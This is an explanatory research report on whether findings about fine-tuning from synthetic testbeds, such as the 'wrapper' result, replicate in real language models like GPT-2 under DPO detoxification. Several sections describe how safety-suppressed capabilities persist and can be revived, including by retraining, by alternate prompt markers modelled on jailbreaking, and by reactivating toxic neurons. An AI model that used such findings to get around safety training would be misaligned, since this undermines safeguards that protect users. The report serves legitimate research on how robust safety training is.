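# Whether fine-tuning findings from synthetic testbeds replicate in real language models

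## Synthetic testbeds, real models and what counts as a replication

A synthetic testbed is a small neural network whose task, training data or internal algorithm a researcher has specified in advance, so the researcher knows at least roughly what a correct explanation of it would be. Researchers use these models to study fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general language model into a chat assistant or a coding tool, or teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The central result comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, in which Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's existing capabilities and usually adds a small, localized change on top of them, which they named a wrapper. A little more training could undo the wrapper. If the same is true of the language models people use, a dangerous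 skill that safety training appears to have removed is probably still there. But most of the evidence came from synthetic testbeds, which differ from real language models in many ways at once.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the parts of a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge body of text well. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Jain and colleagues use the term only for continued training with a reduced learning rate (the size of each adjustment), often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Others also include methods that do not aim at next-token prediction, such as direct preference optimization (DPO),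 which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. In this report, a real language model is one pretrained on a broad corpus of natural text, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) upwards.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a now standard description of how transformers work internally. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The running total, which is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added, is called the residual stream. Because layers add to this total rather than overwrite it, any later layer can use what an earlier one added. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers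 wide.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a head moves information from one token's position to another's. It might copy a name from early in a sentence to the end, where the model has to produce it. The MLP part handles each position on its own. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote its output as a weighted sum:

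MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream at one position and f is a simple nonlinear function. The key vectors kᵢ and value vectors vᵢ are part of the weights, so they don't change with the input. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the input and sets how much of vᵢ is added to the residual stream. It is large when x points in the direction of kᵢ. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in every layer, close to 100,000 in all. Some have a fairly clear meaning. For example, Geva and colleagues found one in GPT-2 that raises the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". Many are less clear. Human annotators could match 37% of the top words of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

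The formula leaves two ways for fine-tuning to stop a model from bringing up coffee. Training could alter the value vector, or it could leave the vector alone and shift x a little, so that x no longer lines up with the key and the coefficient stays near zero. The outputs might look identical, but if training left the value vector in place, a later change could switch it back on.

### Looking inside a model

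A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, to test whether they carry some piece of information. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the last-layer residual stream of GPT-2 medium, and it separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. A high score shows that the information is available at that point, but not that the model uses it.

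Pruning goes further by deleting weights or neurons to see what changes. For example, Jain and colleagues deleted between five and fifteen neurons from a fine-tuned counting model, and its original counting skill came back. In ablation, a milder method, the researcher overwrites a component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for its behaviour on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and 26 attention heads are mainly responsible for this prediction. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the duplicate, and some copy the remaining name to the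 output.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit reproduces when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Wang and colleagues calculated 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit, based on the difference between the circuit's performance and the full model's. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio, so a circuit with 72% accuracy inside a model with 82% scores 0.88. A circuit can score high and still omit heads that the model can use for the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name-copying heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A cruder circuit without those backup heads had scored about as well on faithfulness.

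Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to measure its effect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation pasted in at one layer and position. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information about which landmark the sentence concerns.

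The direction of a patch determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The choice of prompts also affects what patching locates. Prompts that differ only in landmark, such as the Colosseum and the Louvre, show where the model handles landmarks, and prompts that differ only in language, such as English and Italian, show where it handles language.

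### Why build a testbed, and of what kind

If a chat model fails at a task after fine-tuning and succeeds again after fifty more steps of training, it may have kept the skill in its weights throughout, or it may have quickly relearned it because it already had most of what the skill requires. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model could do beforehand and what its training data contained, and nobody knows either in enough detail for a real language model. Jain and colleagues gave this as their reason for working with artificial tasks. Methods for finding circuits are also hard to check because, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*, nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter.

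Compiled models give the most control. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a program written in a small language called RASP directly into transformer weights, without any training. One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer. No two variables share a dimension.

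That tidiness is also what makes compiled models a doubtful guide. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that they show no superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. (Their own benchmark is a compromise, with trained weights and a circuit fixed in advance.)

Grammar-trained models are closer to real language models because they learn their weights from data. The data come from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules that expand a starting symbol into a string, with a probability for each choice. Jain and colleagues put markers in front of each string to indicate which task to perform on it, such as counting a certain letter. The researcher no longer knows the algorithm, because the model learns it in training. But unlike with web text, the researcher still knows every task in the data and decides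 how often each one appears.

Models trained on simple stories are the most realistic testbeds. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters (weights) trained on these stories learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs, which models with around 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text rarely manage. A researcher can leave all stories with a plot twist out of the training data and so know that a model never saw one. But the model's internal workings are about as hard to understand as GPT-2's.

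### What has to match

A study can replicate a testbed result only if it tests the same claim, and often it does not. The wrapper result combines several claims: the old capability remains (preservation), the change sits in few components (localization), and the capability returns after little retraining (revival). One of these can hold without the others. A change spread thinly over every layer could leave the old capability intact and still contradict localization, and a skill might return quickly after a real deletion if it is easy to learn. Prakash and colleagues write that their finding in Llama-7B, a real model, "resonates" with that of Jain and colleagues. It does bear on preservation, but they studied a skill that fine-tuning had improved, so there was nothing to revive.

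The training objective has to match too. Jain and colleagues continued training on new data, whereas Lee and colleagues used DPO, which penalizes departures from the original model and so might well preserve more of it or spread the change differently.

The method used to find circuits can also affect whether a result appears to replicate. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two automatic circuit-finding methods on the same tasks in the same five models. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means disjoint, the two methods' circuits for a single task overlapped by 0.23. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A study that uses one method on a toy model and another on a real one could therefore report a difference in mechanism where there is none. The overlap between tasks also matters, because finding the same components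 before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a skill survived if those components turn up for nearly every task.

The last thing to match is the comparison model, which is much harder to get when studying real models. Finding that a skill came back quickly means little without knowing how quickly a model that never had the skill would learn it. Jain and colleagues had such a model, whose pretraining stories contained no twists. Almost nobody can afford to pretrain a large language model a second time with one skill left out, so studies of real models usually use the original model as their baseline. That baseline shows what fine-tuning changed, but not how fast a model without the skill would learn it.

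### Behaviour, mechanism and conditions

A replication can succeed at one level and fail at another. The least demanding level is behaviour, where the real model also loses a skill and regains it quickly. This result is useful, particularly to anyone worried about safety training, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves this way.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that models can do the same task with different mechanisms. They built transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and check it, while others look for duplicates by counting. All reach at least 96% accuracy, and you could not tell from their outputs which method each one uses. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 models and the Pythia family of open research models also use different circuits. Sun and Toneva's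 similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. So if a testbed mechanism is missing from GPT-2, the gap between toy and real models need not be the reason, because real models also differ from one another.

Replicating a mechanism therefore requires saying what "the same mechanism" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott then tracked attention heads that look at the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random starting points each. The heads emerged at very similar times, after roughly 2 billion tokens,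 but their positions varied much more. The claim that fine-tuning preserves a capability is about function and could plausibly carry over to real models. Jain and colleagues also often observed that the wrapper sits in the later half of the network, but this is a claim about position, and it would not be very surprising if it did not carry over.

The hardest and most informative level of replication is reproducing the conditions under which a finding holds. Whether Jain and colleagues found a wrapper depended on the learning rate, how often the relevant skill had appeared in pretraining, and how well the old skill suited the new task. A full replication would vary these factors in a real model and check whether the wrapper appears and disappears as predicted. Finding or not finding a wrapper in a single real model settles little, because the original claim was that fine-tuning *rarely* alters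 capabilities, and one case can't show how often something happens.

### Six reasons a result might not transfer

Four visible differences between toy and real models might explain why their results differ. The first is scale. A compiled counter with one working attention head has no backup for it, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads, some of which compensate when others fail. The second is superposition. Where features share neurons and directions, there may be no small edit that changes one feature without affecting the rest. The third is breadth of data, which could matter because web text exercises the same skill in countless settings, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may affect only some of them. The fourth is training duration. The DPO run of Lee and colleagues ended after about 6,000 pairs of continuations, and a change that looks superficial at that point might become deeper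 with more training.

A different training objective or a different measurement could make two studies disagree even about the same model. These explanations are easier to overlook because they aren't specific to toy models. Lee and colleagues, who found small changes distributed across all layers where Jain and colleagues had found localized ones, conjecture that the penalty built into DPO may be responsible. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the conclusion of a patching experiment. Both explanations are worth checking first, if only because running DPO on a toy model, or the same patching method on both models, takes far less compute than pretraining a new language model to find out whether size was the problem.

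## The testbed claims and the conditions attached to them

Jain and colleagues stated the wrapper result in general terms, and other researchers still cite it that way. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), for instance, cites their paper as one of four sources for the statement that capabilities which seem lost after fine-tuning are "often still there". The experiments support a narrower claim. Preservation, localization and revival each held under somewhat different conditions, and a test of any one of them on a real language model has to reproduce the conditions under which it held.

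### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

For Jain and colleagues, a capability is a rule that turns data into an answer, such as counting the letter a in a string. They split each input x into an identifier, which tells the model which capability to use, and the data x_d to use it on. In a request to a chatbot, the identifier might be "summarize this" and the data the article underneath. A model M with L layers possesses capability C, with rule f_C, if for every input carrying C's identifier there is some layer l ≤ L where

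Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Read_l is a linear probe on layer l, so a model counts as having a capability if a probe can extract the right answer from one of its layers, even when the model's output is wrong. For example, a model that always gives the wrong count still has the capability to count if the right number is readable in its third layer. This is a sensible way to define a hidden skill, but it makes preservation easier to establish than it would be under the everyday meaning of "can still do it." Jain and colleagues call the definition idealized and don't expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it.

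Relevance describes how useful an old capability C is for the new task. Suppose fine-tuning can turn the old rule f_C into g ∘ f_C, which applies f_C and then a further step g. C is strongly relevant if g ∘ f_C gives correct answers on the fine-tuning data and on the task in general, and weakly relevant if it gives correct answers only on the fine-tuning data because of an accidental pattern there.

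Their example is a model that has to continue a film review in the same spirit. Recognizing the writer's sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant. Unhappy reviewers use more negative words, so spotting them works on most reviews, but it fails on "The movie was definitely not bad".

Jain and colleagues call the step g a wrapper only when the old skill is weakly relevant and they can find specific neurons or layers that seem to carry out g. Localization is therefore partly built into the term, but the experiments can still show how often fine-tuning produces a wrapper.

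### The counting experiment

The main experiment uses a six-layer model with about 3 million parameters, trained on a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). Pretraining covers five kinds of task, including counting a letter and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. In the counting task, the model receives a letter and a string and has to output how often the letter occurs in the last 40 positions. Fine-tuning then trains the model only on counting the letter b.

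Jain and colleagues planted a spurious pattern in some of the fine-tuning data, where each string has exactly one more b than a. A model that can already count a's doesn't need to learn to count b's in these strings. If a string has 12 a's, the model can count them as before and add 1 to get the correct answer, 13. But on a new string with 12 a's and 7 b's, the same model will answer 13 instead of 7.

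The testbed experiments varied three things. The first was pretraining exposure, or how often each letter came up in the counting task. With low exposure, 99.9% of these tasks were about *a* and 0.1% about *b*. With medium exposure the split was 90% and 10%, and with high exposure it was 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*. The second was the share of fine-tuning strings with the planted correlation, which was 0%, 50%, 80% or 100%. The third was whether the test strings had the correlation, and every model was tested on both kinds.

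The third was the learning rate. The main experiments used a medium rate of 10⁻⁵ and a small rate of 10⁻⁶, which Jain and colleagues describe as 10 and 100 times below the pretraining average. The pretraining rate peaked at 10⁻³, so the two rates are 100 and 1,000 times below the peak. The appendix adds a large rate of 10⁻⁴, which their description implies is about the pretraining average. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 iterations (updates of the weights), after up to 200,000 in pretraining.

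Exposure to b is a proxy for relevance here. After the full 200,000 iterations of pretraining, a model with low exposure to b counted a perfectly but counted b correctly only 27% of the time, so its best available skill was counting a, which is only weakly relevant. Models with medium or high exposure already counted b with 99.9% accuracy, a strongly relevant skill. The percentages don't mean much on their own, however, because the total amount of practice seems to matter as well as b's share of it. After only 50,000 iterations, a model with medium exposure counted b correctly just 16% of the time.

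### When the models took the shortcut

The results below are for models fine-tuned at the medium learning rate for all 10,000 iterations. Before fine-tuning, each model counted occurrences of "a" almost perfectly.

| Share of counting tasks about b in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Accuracy on b, correlation absent | Accuracy on b, correlation present | Accuracy on a, correlation absent |
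|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 99.8% | 79.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | all | 0% | 100% | 17.5% |
| 10% | none | 99.9% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| 10% | all | 3.6% | 100% | 13.5% |
| 30% | none | 100% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| 30% | all | 19.6% | 100% | 41.2% |

The second row is the clearest case of a shortcut. The model is always right when b occurs once more than a and always wrong otherwise, as it would be if it counted a and added one. In the first row, without the correlation, the same pretrained model learned to count b properly, so fine-tuning at this rate could teach a skill that pretraining had barely covered. The model also lost most of its ability to output the count of a.

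I did not expect the results in the fourth and sixth rows. These models could count b before fine-tuning, but after 10,000 iterations on perfectly correlated data they could no longer do so on ordinary strings.

The loss was gradual, and the high-exposure model still scored 90% after 1,000 iterations. Jain and colleagues emphasize instead that models with enough exposure resist the shortcut as long as the correlation is imperfect. When the correlation held in 80% of the fine-tuning strings, the medium- and high-exposure models still counted b almost perfectly.

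The learning rate mattered most for the low-exposure model. On the same 80% mixture, it reached 86% on uncorrelated strings at the medium rate and only 9% at the small rate. Presumably, at the small rate the model had time to adjust an existing answer but not to build a new counter.

### Localization: deleting a few neurons

Accuracy alone can't show whether the model counts a and adds one. To look for the added step, Jain and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on counting a and deleted the neurons whose removal, by their calculation, should most reduce its error. In low-exposure models, deleting five to fifteen neurons brought back the old skill while accuracy on b fell.

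The method chooses neurons using the correct answers for the old task, so it would probably find some improvement in almost any model. The result is persuasive because it took so few deletions and the new behaviour disappeared as the old one returned. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a* by more than 60 percentage points.

This claim also has the strictest conditions. The single-weight result appeared only after fine-tuning on correlated data. In the PCFG models with low exposure, the small learning rate produced a wrapper whether or not the data had the correlation. The medium rate produced one only with correlated data, and the large rate only when every string had the correlation. So the higher the learning rate, the more the new task had to resemble the old one for the change to stay small.

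Results were more mixed for strongly relevant skills. At the large rate, Jain and colleagues sometimes found what they call an inhibitor, a localized change that blocks the old skill instead of building on it. In those cases, deleting neurons only partly restored the old skill, and mainly in models with the longest pretraining. An inhibitor is arguably closer to what people imagine safety training does, but there is less evidence for it.

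### Preservation: reading the old count

To test whether the fine-tuned models still represented the old count, Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each layer. In most conditions, the probe recovered the count of a about as well as it did from the original model. It did worse on the low-exposure model at the medium rate. The large rate reduced the probe's accuracy further, again mostly with low exposure.

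The more often the fine-tuning data contained the correlation, the better the probe could read the count of a. This makes sense, because a model that answers "a plus one" has to keep counting a. The result may not generalize to safety training, which usually does not require the old computation to continue. For example, a model can refuse to explain how to make a poison without first working out how to make it.

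Jain and colleagues ran a closer version, in which they trained models to give the count of b when the input asked for the count of a, so that the old answer was wrong. Probes could still recover the count of a from most of these models, with the same exception for low exposure and the medium rate.

Compiled models allow a more direct look. Lindner and colleagues had suggested using them to isolate phenomena that occur in real networks. In the compiled counter, every position attends to the a's in the string. After fine-tuning on fully correlated data, it still attended to the a's and hardly at all to the b's, although it now gave the right count of b on 98% of correlated strings. On uncorrelated strings it was right 0.2% of the time. Without the correlation, the same learning rate taught it to attend to the b's, but it went on attending to the a's too. (Attention shows where a head gets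 its information, not what the model does with it, so this is best read together with the accuracy figures.)

Perhaps the best evidence for preservation comes from an appendix experiment modelled on jailbreaking, the practice of wording a request to get around a model's restrictions. Jain and colleagues gave a PCFG model three markers that all meant "count". In pretraining, the first appeared with all the letters and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b using the first marker. Afterwards the model failed to count a when prompted with that marker, but counted it perfectly when prompted with either of the others, provided that exposure to b had been high enough.

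No training took place between the failure and the success, so fast relearning can't explain the success. But fine-tuning never covered the other two markers, so a safety team that trained on many phrasings of a dangerous request might get a different result. Some of the same researchers later built a testbed for safety training in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) and again concluded that the training changes a model only minimally.

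### Revival: how quickly the old skill returns

The evidence for the third claim comes from reverse fine-tuning, which means training the fine-tuned model on the original task again. Jain and colleagues used a lower learning rate than in the fine-tuning itself, reasoning that if small adjustments were enough to restore a skill, it had never been lost. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and trained it to count a for the first time.

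Models with medium or high exposure to b regained the old skill within about 100 to 1,000 iterations, and low-exposure models took about 3,000. The comparison model took 4,500 and regained the skill only at the medium rate. The head start was therefore large for strongly relevant skills but much smaller, at 3,000 iterations against 4,500, for the weakly relevant skills that the wrapper account is mainly about.

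Revival was less sensitive to the learning rate than localization was. Fine-tuning at the large rate cut the high-exposure models' accuracy at counting a to 12–24%, but retraining at the small rate still restored it. The models that had learned to give the count of b instead of a recovered about as quickly as the others.

It is less clear what a fast recovery proves. Jain and colleagues say that earlier work on the speed of adaptation could make their argument formal. As part of that work, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol and Bengio, 2020) examines whether a model with the correct causal direction adapts fastest when something in the data changes. It studies simple models of cause and effect, not language models. The analysis justified treating speed as a sign of how far the weights have to move, but it also found situations where the model with the wrong direction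 adapted faster. By analogy, a fast recovery is good evidence that the fine-tuned weights are close to weights that do the old task, but weaker evidence that the old mechanism is intact.

### Stories without twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter models on the TinyStories data, in which each story follows an instruction listing features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist. They then tried three ways of removing the models' ability to write twists. In filtering, they continued training on stories without twists. In randomisation, they also added the "twist" label to stories that had no twist, which trained the model to ignore the request. In mix and match, they relabelled foreshadowing as "twist".

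*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that if a capability has been completely removed, restoring it should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. The control model, pretrained on stories without twists, allows this standard to be applied. The table shows the percentage of generated stories that had a twist during reverse fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, which was 92% accurate on held-out stories, classified them.

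| Removal method and learning rate | Start | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
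| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering and mix-and-match had not removed the behaviour, so their fast recovery is weak evidence. Randomisation is the fair comparison because it started at the same 12% as the control. The randomisation models were ahead after 30 and 300 iterations, and the control had caught up by 3,000.

The percentages are also noisier than they look. All but one of the 28 match a multiple of one sixteenth after rounding, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the 56% and 31% after 30 iterations represent nine stories and five. The training loss is better evidence. On stories with twists, it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the control never reached.

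The probe results agreed with this. Probes detected twists in the models fine-tuned at the small rate nearly as well as in the original model, and somewhat less well at the medium rate. But all the accuracies, including those for the control, were roughly between 85% and 95%. Probes could evidently get much of what they need to recognize a twist from a model that had never trained on one, so this test had little room to show a loss. A similar problem may affect revival in real models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports a much smaller head start for previously learned skills in web-text models than in chess models.

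### When the old skill did not survive

Jain and colleagues also found cases where fine-tuning did real damage. When they fine-tuned the compiled counter at their highest rate for such models, 10⁻¹, on data without the correlation, it stopped attending to the a's and learned to count b in a different way. Reverse fine-tuning at a small rate didn't bring the old skill back. (Rates for compiled models are not comparable with those for the PCFG models, because the researchers used a different training algorithm.)

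A second compiled model was more fragile. It found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first layer and reading off the fifth in its last. The new task was to return a letter of a different rank, which also requires sorting. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning changed only the reading step, and accuracy reached 91%. At 10⁻³, it damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was 29%. The counter had kept its old skill even at 10⁻², ten times that rate. Even three-layer compiled models share no single learning rate below which fine-tuning is reliably superficial, and it would be surprising if real language models did.

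The length of training also limits the testbed claims. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that was pretrained on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned on a version with half the rules deleted, and then retrained on the full grammar from checkpoints throughout the fine-tuning. The deleted rules took longer to return from later checkpoints. From earlier ones, the network relearned most of the rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but with enough fine-tuning this advantage disappeared. Jain and colleagues stopped at 10,000 iterations, so their revival times can't show whether the skills they recovered would have lasted through longer training.

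## Testing whether a suppressed behaviour is still stored: toxicity after preference optimization

Toxic language provided an early test of the preservation claim in a real language model. GPT-2 learned to produce swearing and insults from web text, and a short round of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it produce them much less often. This is in one way a harder case than the counting testbed, because a model that avoids insults doesn't need to keep the ability to produce them. Lee and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 medium in early 2024. Later work has superseded part of their explanation, but their finding that the toxic parts of the model survive DPO has held up.

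### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

The probe that separated toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy is a single direction in the last layer's residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained it on a public collection of 561,808 labelled online comments, holding back a tenth for testing. They then searched the MLP layers for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction and kept the closest 128. Value vectors are weights, so researchers can check directly whether training has changed them. One of the most toxic, in layer 19, raises the probability of several swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, does the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

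Lee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what GPT-2 writes by giving it 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic continuations. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The unmodified model averaged 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of the probe direction from the last layer lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting the layer-19 value vector alone lowered it to 0.305. Both changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The directions clearly affect the output, but these results don't show how much of the toxicity normally comes from any one value vector.

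### The DPO run

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 training pairs from Wikipedia prompts. The preferred text was GPT-2's own most likely continuation of the prompt. For the rejected text, they used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic language during generation. Because they also used this probe to identify the toxic value vectors, the link between those vectors and the training data probably looks stronger than it would with insults written by people.

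The training minimizes this loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P = π_θ(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w) and N = π_θ(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w)

Here w is the prompt, y₊ the harmless continuation and y₋ the toxic one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and π_ref is the probability from the frozen original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios P and N. At the start the two models are identical, so P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the harmless continuation becomes twice as likely and the toxic one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. Training can lower the loss by raising P, lowering N or both. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the continuations, so it can fall whether the toxic vectors disappear or merely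 stay inactive.

Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. General text prediction worsened slightly, by about as much as it did with the subtractions. Given the prompt "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word, while the new model wrote "cow, this is a great book!" The swear word was still among the new model's five most likely next words.

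Preference optimization had hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors and the key vectors that activate them, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction.

### How small changes add up to an offset

The coefficient that scales each value vector depends on how well the residual stream lines up with the matching key vector. In the trained model, the most toxic value vectors had lower coefficients on the same prompts. The key vectors had barely changed, so the residual stream must have moved. Lee and colleagues compared the two models just before the MLP part of layer 19 and found that the residual stream had shifted in roughly the same direction on every prompt, away from the region where the toxic vector becomes active. They call this shift an offset.

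They then traced the offset back to the value vectors in earlier layers, most of which had shifted slightly in the *opposite* direction to the residual stream. These shifts produce the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative coefficient instead of zero. (A neuron here means a key vector together with its value vector and coefficient.) Most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and multiplying a small backward shift by a negative coefficient gives a small push forwards.

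A rough calculation shows how tiny changes can move the residual stream much further than any single weight moves. Suppose all 4,096 value vectors in a layer move backwards by one unit, and each has a coefficient of −0.1. Each vector then pushes the residual stream forwards by 0.1 units, so together they push it about 410 units, and ten such layers push it about 4,100. The real shifts are not perfectly aligned, so this is an upper limit for coefficients of that size.

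Lee and colleagues tested their account by reactivating the toxic behaviour in the trained model, which shows that the ability was still there. This agrees with the testbed's finding that fine-tuning preserves abilities, but not with its finding that the change is localized, because here the change is spread thinly over many layers rather than confined to a few late neurons. This may be because DPO ties the trained model to the reference model, as Lee and colleagues suspect.

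The evidence for preservation has limits. Training on 6,000 pairs, four per update, takes only about 1,500 updates, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, so a large change in the weights would have been surprising. Toxicity is also an unusual thing to remove. The pairs teach the model to prefer one style of continuation over another, and a value vector that promotes "garbage" and "trash" has many innocent uses. Fine-tuning might affect a rarely used piece of dangerous knowledge differently.

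### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Lee and colleagues had described lower activation of the toxic vectors as the way DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction this accounts for, in a study they revised in 2025. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, was one of them. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their learning rate was ten times higher, and they added an explicit penalty for drifting away from the original model. The value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions. (That is less strict than it sounds, since two vectors of equal length can have this similarity and still differ by 14% of their length.)

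In each model, Yang and colleagues picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. In the pre-DPO model, they fixed each of these neurons' coefficients at its post-DPO average. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, this patch should reproduce most of its effect.

It did not. In GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, while the patch lowered it only to 0.465. The share of the effect that the patch reproduced is therefore

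(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

The same calculation for the other models gives even lower shares. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so they are not comparable with the 0.453 and 0.208 above.)

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
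| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.14% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Gemma's is calculated from a difference of 0.006 between scores rounded to three decimals, so it could be between about 2% and 3%. Mistral's score after DPO is 0.191 in one of the paper's tables and 0.221 in another, and using the second figure would raise Mistral's percentage to 18%. Neither problem changes the conclusion that most of the effect comes from somewhere else.

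The toxic neurons still have a disproportionately large effect. In GPT-2 medium, the 256 toxic neurons are about 0.26% of all neurons but account for almost a quarter of DPO's effect. In Llama, they are 0.06% and account for 3%. Many of them have no obvious connection to toxic words. In Mistral, only 14 had a recognizably toxic word among their top ten, and patching those 14 reproduced just 0.63% of DPO's effect.

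None of this undermines the reactivation result. Yang and colleagues found that quietening the toxic neurons is mostly not enough to make a toxic model behave like the trained one. The trained model could still be capable of producing toxic text even if the account of how training suppressed it is wrong or incomplete.

### The four neuron groups

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pushes the residual stream towards toxicity before and after DPO. They measured this push by multiplying the neuron's coefficient by the component of its value vector along the probe direction. Depending on the model, the push became less toxic in 52% to 58% of neurons and more toxic in all the others. DPO's overall effect is the difference between these two large, opposing sets of changes.

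The neurons that moved in the less toxic direction fall into four groups, depending on whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before DPO.

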